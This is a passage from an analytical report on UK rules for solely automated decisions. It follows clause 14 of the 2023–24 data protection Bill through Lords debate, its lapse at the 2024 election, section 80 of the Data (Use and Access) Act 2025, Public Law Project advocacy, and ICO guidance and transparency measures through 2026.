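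This test helps the person affected, who would not have to prove that the officer had rubber-stamped the rating. It is also easy to meet, because any output that a decision-maker considers might have changed the result. A cautious authority would therefore probably have had to offer the safeguards in nearly every such case.

Camrose called the test an "entirely separate threshold" and said it was unnecessary because the safeguards for solely automated decisions were robust. But those safeguards would not have applied to the decisions in question. He gave a better answer to two related amendments, which would have covered "predominantly" or "partly" automated decisions. Clement-Jones feared that organisations would escape the rules by adding token human involvement. Camrose replied that cursory approval did not count as meaningful under the Bill, and that general duties of fairness and transparency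 applied to partly automated decisions anyway.

Labour and the Green peer Baroness Bennett wanted the Bill to specify what meaningful human involvement required. Labour's version called for a reviewer with the training to understand the data and the authority to change the decision. Camrose said the requirements would vary with context and that ministers could clarify them later by regulations, under one of the delegated powers that peers were trying to restrict.

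Clement-Jones also proposed applying Article 22B's restriction to all personal data, which would have largely reversed the government's change. Camrose said this would impede the use of automation. Redrafting would not have resolved their disagreement, because it was about the purpose of the clause.

### Could ministers weaken the safeguards?

DSIT maintained that the power "cannot be exercised to weaken the protections", because ministers could only "vary" the four safeguards in Article 22C, not remove them.

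The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks Bills for excessive ministerial powers, disagreed. Its *10th Report of Session 2023–24* (2024) pointed out that ministers could vary a safeguard by limiting it to certain decisions or circumstances. For instance, they might keep the right to human intervention only for benefit payments above a certain amount. The committee recommended that the Bill bar ministers from using the power to reduce protection, and wanted the same limit in the rules for law enforcement.

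Labour's Baroness Jones tabled amendments 58 and 73 to put this into effect. Clement-Jones's amendments 53 and 54 also dealt with the powers to define key terms. They would have let ministers declare only that human involvement was not meaningful or that a decision had a significant effect. Regulations could then have brought more decisions within the rules without taking any out. Clement-Jones warned that, without such limits, a minister could respond to another A-level grading scandal by declaring that the use of an algorithm had no significant effect.

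Camrose first repeated that ministers could not remove the original safeguards. This corrected Clement-Jones, who had said they could, but it did not answer the committee. When Jones pressed him, he said he understood the concern that varying the safeguards might diminish them, but that this was "of course, not the intention". He promised to keep looking for a way to address the concern.

The committee had the better argument, because a minister's stated intention does not bind later ministers, and amendment 58 would only have held the government to what DSIT said the Bill already meant. Camrose noted that both Houses would have to approve any regulations and that ministers would have to consult the ICO. But Clement-Jones had told peers two days earlier that MPs last rejected regulations under this procedure in 1978.

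### The attempt to delete clause 14

Clement-Jones and Kamall gave notice that they would oppose keeping clause 14 in the Bill, and JUSTICE urged peers to support them. JUSTICE complained about the lack of safeguards before a decision, citing *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), in which the Supreme Court set out the long-established principle that people facing a drastic use of state power should have notice and a chance to respond beforehand.

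Clement-Jones drew heavily on both briefings. JUSTICE had given three reasons why the safeguards were inadequate, the first being that they "shift the burden to the individual", and Clement-Jones gave the same three in the same order. In presenting amendment 76, he repeated JUSTICE and PLP's statement that it "puts the onus on them [public bodies] to ensure safety and prevent harm". He named neither organisation in these passages, although two days earlier Bennett had praised JUSTICE's briefing on clause 14. The shared wording shows that the briefings influenced what he said, but does not establish who drafted his amendments.

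Baroness Kidron and the Conservative Baroness Harding supported deletion. Harding said that the change might turn out to be right but that society needed to debate it properly first. Kamall arrived too late to speak.

Peers approved clause 14 on 27 March with only technical government changes, which brought its wording on sensitive data into line with existing law. Clement-Jones withdrew amendment 74 and did not move the other four new clauses. These outcomes are weak evidence of how much support the proposals had, because this stage took place in Grand Committee, where peers do not vote. They normally withdraw contested amendments there and bring them back at the next stage. Clement-Jones told Camrose that most of his colleagues would want to keep questioning whether clause 14 belonged in the Bill.

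## What happened after the Bill fell at the 2024 election?

Peers never reached the report stage, where they could have voted on the amendments that Clement-Jones had withdrawn. They were due to begin it on 10 June 2024, but on 22 May the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, called a general election for 4 July.

In February MPs had passed a carry-over motion that gave the Bill until 12 December to finish, but the motion did not apply after the election. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2024) explained in *UK election call spells end for post-Brexit data protection reform* that such a motion works only between sessions of the same Parliament. A new government that wanted the reforms would have to start again.

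### The wash-up

Unfinished Bills lapse at dissolution, the formal end of a Parliament. In the last few days before dissolution, known as the "wash-up", the government tries to complete as many Bills as it can. It may need the Opposition's co-operation, according to Lewis Silkin's *Parliament has been dissolved so what happened to the bills*, so the parties in effect agree which Bills to finish.

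The 2024 wash-up lasted two days. Kennedys' *Dissolution of UK Parliament* (2024) reports that the session ended on 24 May and Parliament dissolved on 30 May. Bills on digital markets, victims of crime and the media became law on 24 May, but the data protection Bill did not. UK Parliament's record lists it as neither withdrawn nor defeated.

There is little evidence about why the parties left it out. The most specific explanation comes from techUK, a trade body for technology companies that wanted the Bill to pass. Its *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill falls* (2024) gave its "understanding" that members of the Lords could not agree on late amendments from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which would have made banks and other companies share data with the department to help it prevent fraud. The dispute was still going on that month. Parallel Parliament lists a letter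 of 14 May in which a minister, Viscount Younger, answered peers' questions about the measure.

Barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, writing in the chambers' *The Data Brief*, instead attributed the Bill's fate to "unrelated political developments rather than its merits" and thought it had too little political relevance to make the shortlist. Both explanations could be true, since with two days left even a modest dispute might have stopped a Bill that nobody considered urgent.

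Neither account mentions automated decisions. Mishcon de Reya's *The end of the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* adds that, before 22 May, the Bill had seemed destined to pass if there was time, because the main opposition party largely did not oppose it. So there is no good reason to credit PLP and its allies with stopping the Bill.

### Labour brings the clause back

Labour won the election and published its own Data (Use and Access) Bill on 23 October 2024. Clause 80 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, much as clause 14 of the old Bill would have done. Baroness Jones, the minister who introduced the new Bill in the Lords, had tabled several of Labour's amendments to clause 14 seven months earlier.

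Her case for the change was close to Camrose's. In Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024), she said that Article 22 was unclear, so organisations were not confident about when they could take solely automated decisions or which safeguards applied. She said some responded with "hollow attempts at token human involvement". Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, supported the government's position but thought peers should consider putting some uses of AI in automated decisions on a statutory footing. Baroness Kidron asked why the Bill included proposals that Labour had not supported in opposition and left out amendments that it had supported.

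Most of the clause survived unchanged, as the text of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) shows.

| Subject | Clause 14 of the old Bill | Section 80 of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction on solely automated significant decisions | Only for special category data, or where the organisation relies on "recognised legitimate interests" | The same |
| Definition of a solely automated decision | No meaningful human involvement, taking account of profiling | The same |
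| Safeguards | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest the decision | The same four, still without a deadline |
| Ministers' powers over the definitions | Could bring decisions within the rules or take them out | The same |
| Ministers' powers over the safeguards | Could add to them, vary them, or declare what did or did not satisfy them | Can add to them, supplement them, or declare what does not satisfy them |

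The last row shows a real concession. Under the Act, ministers can require extra measures, set out how and when an organisation must provide a safeguard, or rule that a certain practice is not good enough, but they cannot amend Article 22C itself. This stops a minister from, for example, limiting the right to human intervention to large benefit payments, as the Lords committee on delegated powers had feared in 2024. Jones had sought the same restriction on ministers' powers in opposition.

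But ministers can still use their powers over the definitions to narrow the safeguards as well as extend them. Suppose a council's computer stops 200 people's benefits overnight and an official approves the whole list in a minute. A minister could make regulations saying that such approval counts as meaningful human involvement. The decisions would then no longer be solely automated, and none of the four safeguards would apply. Both Houses would have to approve the regulations, and someone might challenge them in court, but Article 22D does not rule them out. For the police, ministers may also use regulations to rewrite the section containing the definitions.

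The intelligence services have a looser test. Their decisions count as "entirely automated" only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. A decision apparently falls outside the rule if someone has that opportunity, even if they don't use it.

### What PLP asked for in 2025

The Public Law Project sent written evidence to the committee of MPs that examined Labour's Bill in early 2025. It made six recommendations, five of them about clause 80 or transparency.

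The most important change PLP proposed in its evidence to MPs was to apply the restriction in Article 22B to all significant decisions, whatever data they used. This would have kept clause 80 but reversed its main effect. The proposal returned to PLP's older position, which its joint briefing to peers in March 2024 had not pressed. According to Big Brother Watch (2025), PLP and others supported an amendment opposing clause 80 altogether while the new Bill was in the Lords.

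PLP accused ministers of "glossing over" that effect. Jones had presented clause 80 as a clarification and told peers that it was meant to ensure meaningful human involvement. When MPs raised the loss of the restriction, the minister who replied talked about the new definition instead. PLP objected that a definition does not restrict anything, because a company could still take a significant decision with no human involvement if it used ordinary data. PLP was right. The definition does stop an organisation from escaping the safeguards by adding a token reviewer, but the ICO's guidance had already ruled that out.

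PLP also pointed out that the DWP cited human involvement as a key safeguard when it used automation to detect benefit fraud. The new law would make that safeguard optional for decisions based on ordinary data.

PLP wanted Article 22C to state the existing time limit and to require a personal notice explaining how and why the organisation had reached its decision. It feared that organisations would otherwise put generic information in an obscure online privacy notice. That may be too pessimistic, since the Article refers to information about decisions taken "in relation to the data subject", which suggests more specific information. PLP's point about timing is stronger, because Article 22C has no equivalent of the timing rules in section 14 of the Data Protection Act.

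PLP asked for a minimum standard of meaningful human involvement that regulations could not change. It took the wording from Jones's own amendment to the old Bill, which called for a trained reviewer with authority to alter the decision, so her government could not easily reject it. The standard would not have settled every case, because a trained official with full authority could still have too little time or trust the computer too much. PLP listed both among the situations that had caused disputes.

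PLP illustrated the difficulty with a December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German company that supplied credit scores to lenders. The court found that producing a score could itself be a solely automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily enough, even though the lender formally decided whether to make the loan.

PLP also asked MPs to remove ministers' power to define which effects are "similarly significant". It gave the example of a computer suspending someone's Universal Credit because it predicts fraud, and a minister declaring that such interim decisions are not similarly significant. The risk is real for interim decisions in general, but this may not be the best example, because suspending a benefit arguably has a legal effect and the power does not cover legal effects.

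The remaining recommendations were to make the ATRS compulsory by law, as PLP and JUSTICE had proposed in 2024, and to remove two unrelated powers over the lawful grounds and purposes for using data. PLP welcomed the government's decision to follow some of the advice the delegated powers committee had given on the old Bill.

PLP no longer asked for the duty of due regard, compulsory algorithmic impact assessments or safeguards for partly automated decisions, although its own examples had best supported the last of these. It also did not mention subject access requests or data protection impact assessments. On these two subjects it had less to oppose, because Labour had dropped the shorter impact assessments and the "vexatious or excessive" ground for refusing access requests, although it kept other changes to access requests, such as those on time limits. Jones told peers that the government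 had removed measures "watering down the accountability framework".

None of PLP's four recommendations on Articles 22B to 22D appears in section 80 as enacted.

### The law since February 2026

The Act received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, but most of section 80 did not take effect then. The government's commencement plan, *Data Use and Access Act 2025* (2025), scheduled the main data protection changes for about six months after Royal Assent. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026), regulations made on 29 January 2026, brought the new rules into force on 5 February, nearly eight months after Royal Assent.

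The old safeguards still apply to decisions that organisations took before 5 February 2026. A claimant whose benefit a council's computer stopped on 4 February could still use section 14, which provides for written notice and gives the claimant one month to ask for a reconsideration. If the computer stopped the benefit a day later, the claimant has to rely on Article 22C.

How much that second claimant gets from Article 22C depends partly on guidance, which has been slow to arrive. The ICO published a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March, almost two months after the law changed. It includes a section on what organisations need to tell people and when, which addresses the gap PLP had complained about. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026). The ICO said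 it would keep the previous version available until it had finalised the new one, so organisations have had only the draft and older guidance on an Article that Parliament has replaced.

The ICO describes the reform in terms closer to PLP's than to Jones's. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying that the Act moves the rules "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". This is a change of principle, as PLP had been telling Parliament since 2022.

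A code of practice on AI and automated decisions should eventually carry more weight than the guidance. Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner to prepare one (Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*, 2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take the finished code into account in relevant cases, as will the regulator (Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice*, 2026). The regulations themselves impose no new duties on businesses, and they stop the independent panel that reviews the code from considering national security matters.

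The regulator was still gathering material for the code in the autumn. On 8 October it asked for evidence about AI agents, systems that can book, buy or share data on someone's behalf, and gave organisations until 20 November to reply. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reported that automated decision-making was one of the six themes in the request and that the answers would inform the code. On 13 November the regulator's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

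The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026. It is run by a board instead of a single commissioner, but DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) states that its role and powers are the same as the ICO's.

### Transparency without a statutory duty

The Act left the ATRS as a policy requirement rather than a legal duty, and the government enforces it through its own spending rules. Jones told peers on 16 December 2024 that a team requesting money for a relevant tool must commit to publishing an ATRS record before it receives the funds. This was a better answer than Camrose gave in March, when he did not know who would make departments comply.

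PLP found several gaps in this check. Jones had not explained what would happen if a team took the money, introduced the tool and then published nothing. The check would not cover projects too small to need spending approval, or tools already in use. The DWP, for instance, was using a machine learning model to look for fraud in applications for advance payments, but had not published a record of it. Departments could also ask DSIT for exemptions, and the government had not disclosed which kinds of tool might qualify.

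PLP acknowledged that departments had published more records under Labour, but in early 2025 its TAG register contained 55 tools that were missing from the government's collection. Some of these tools may fall outside the standard's scope.

Canada's experience suggests that relying on internal rules is risky. Its federal government requires institutions to publish an algorithmic impact assessment before they introduce an automated decision system, but this requirement is government policy, not legislation. On 7 February 2025, PLP found 25 published assessments, while an independent Canadian register had 303 entries. The two lists may not cover the same kinds of system, but that alone probably does not explain such a large difference. PLP concluded that spending controls were unlikely to secure consistent compliance in Britain.

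By September 2026, the minister for digital government was Stephanie Peacock, who had proposed a statutory transparency duty as an opposition MP in May 2023.
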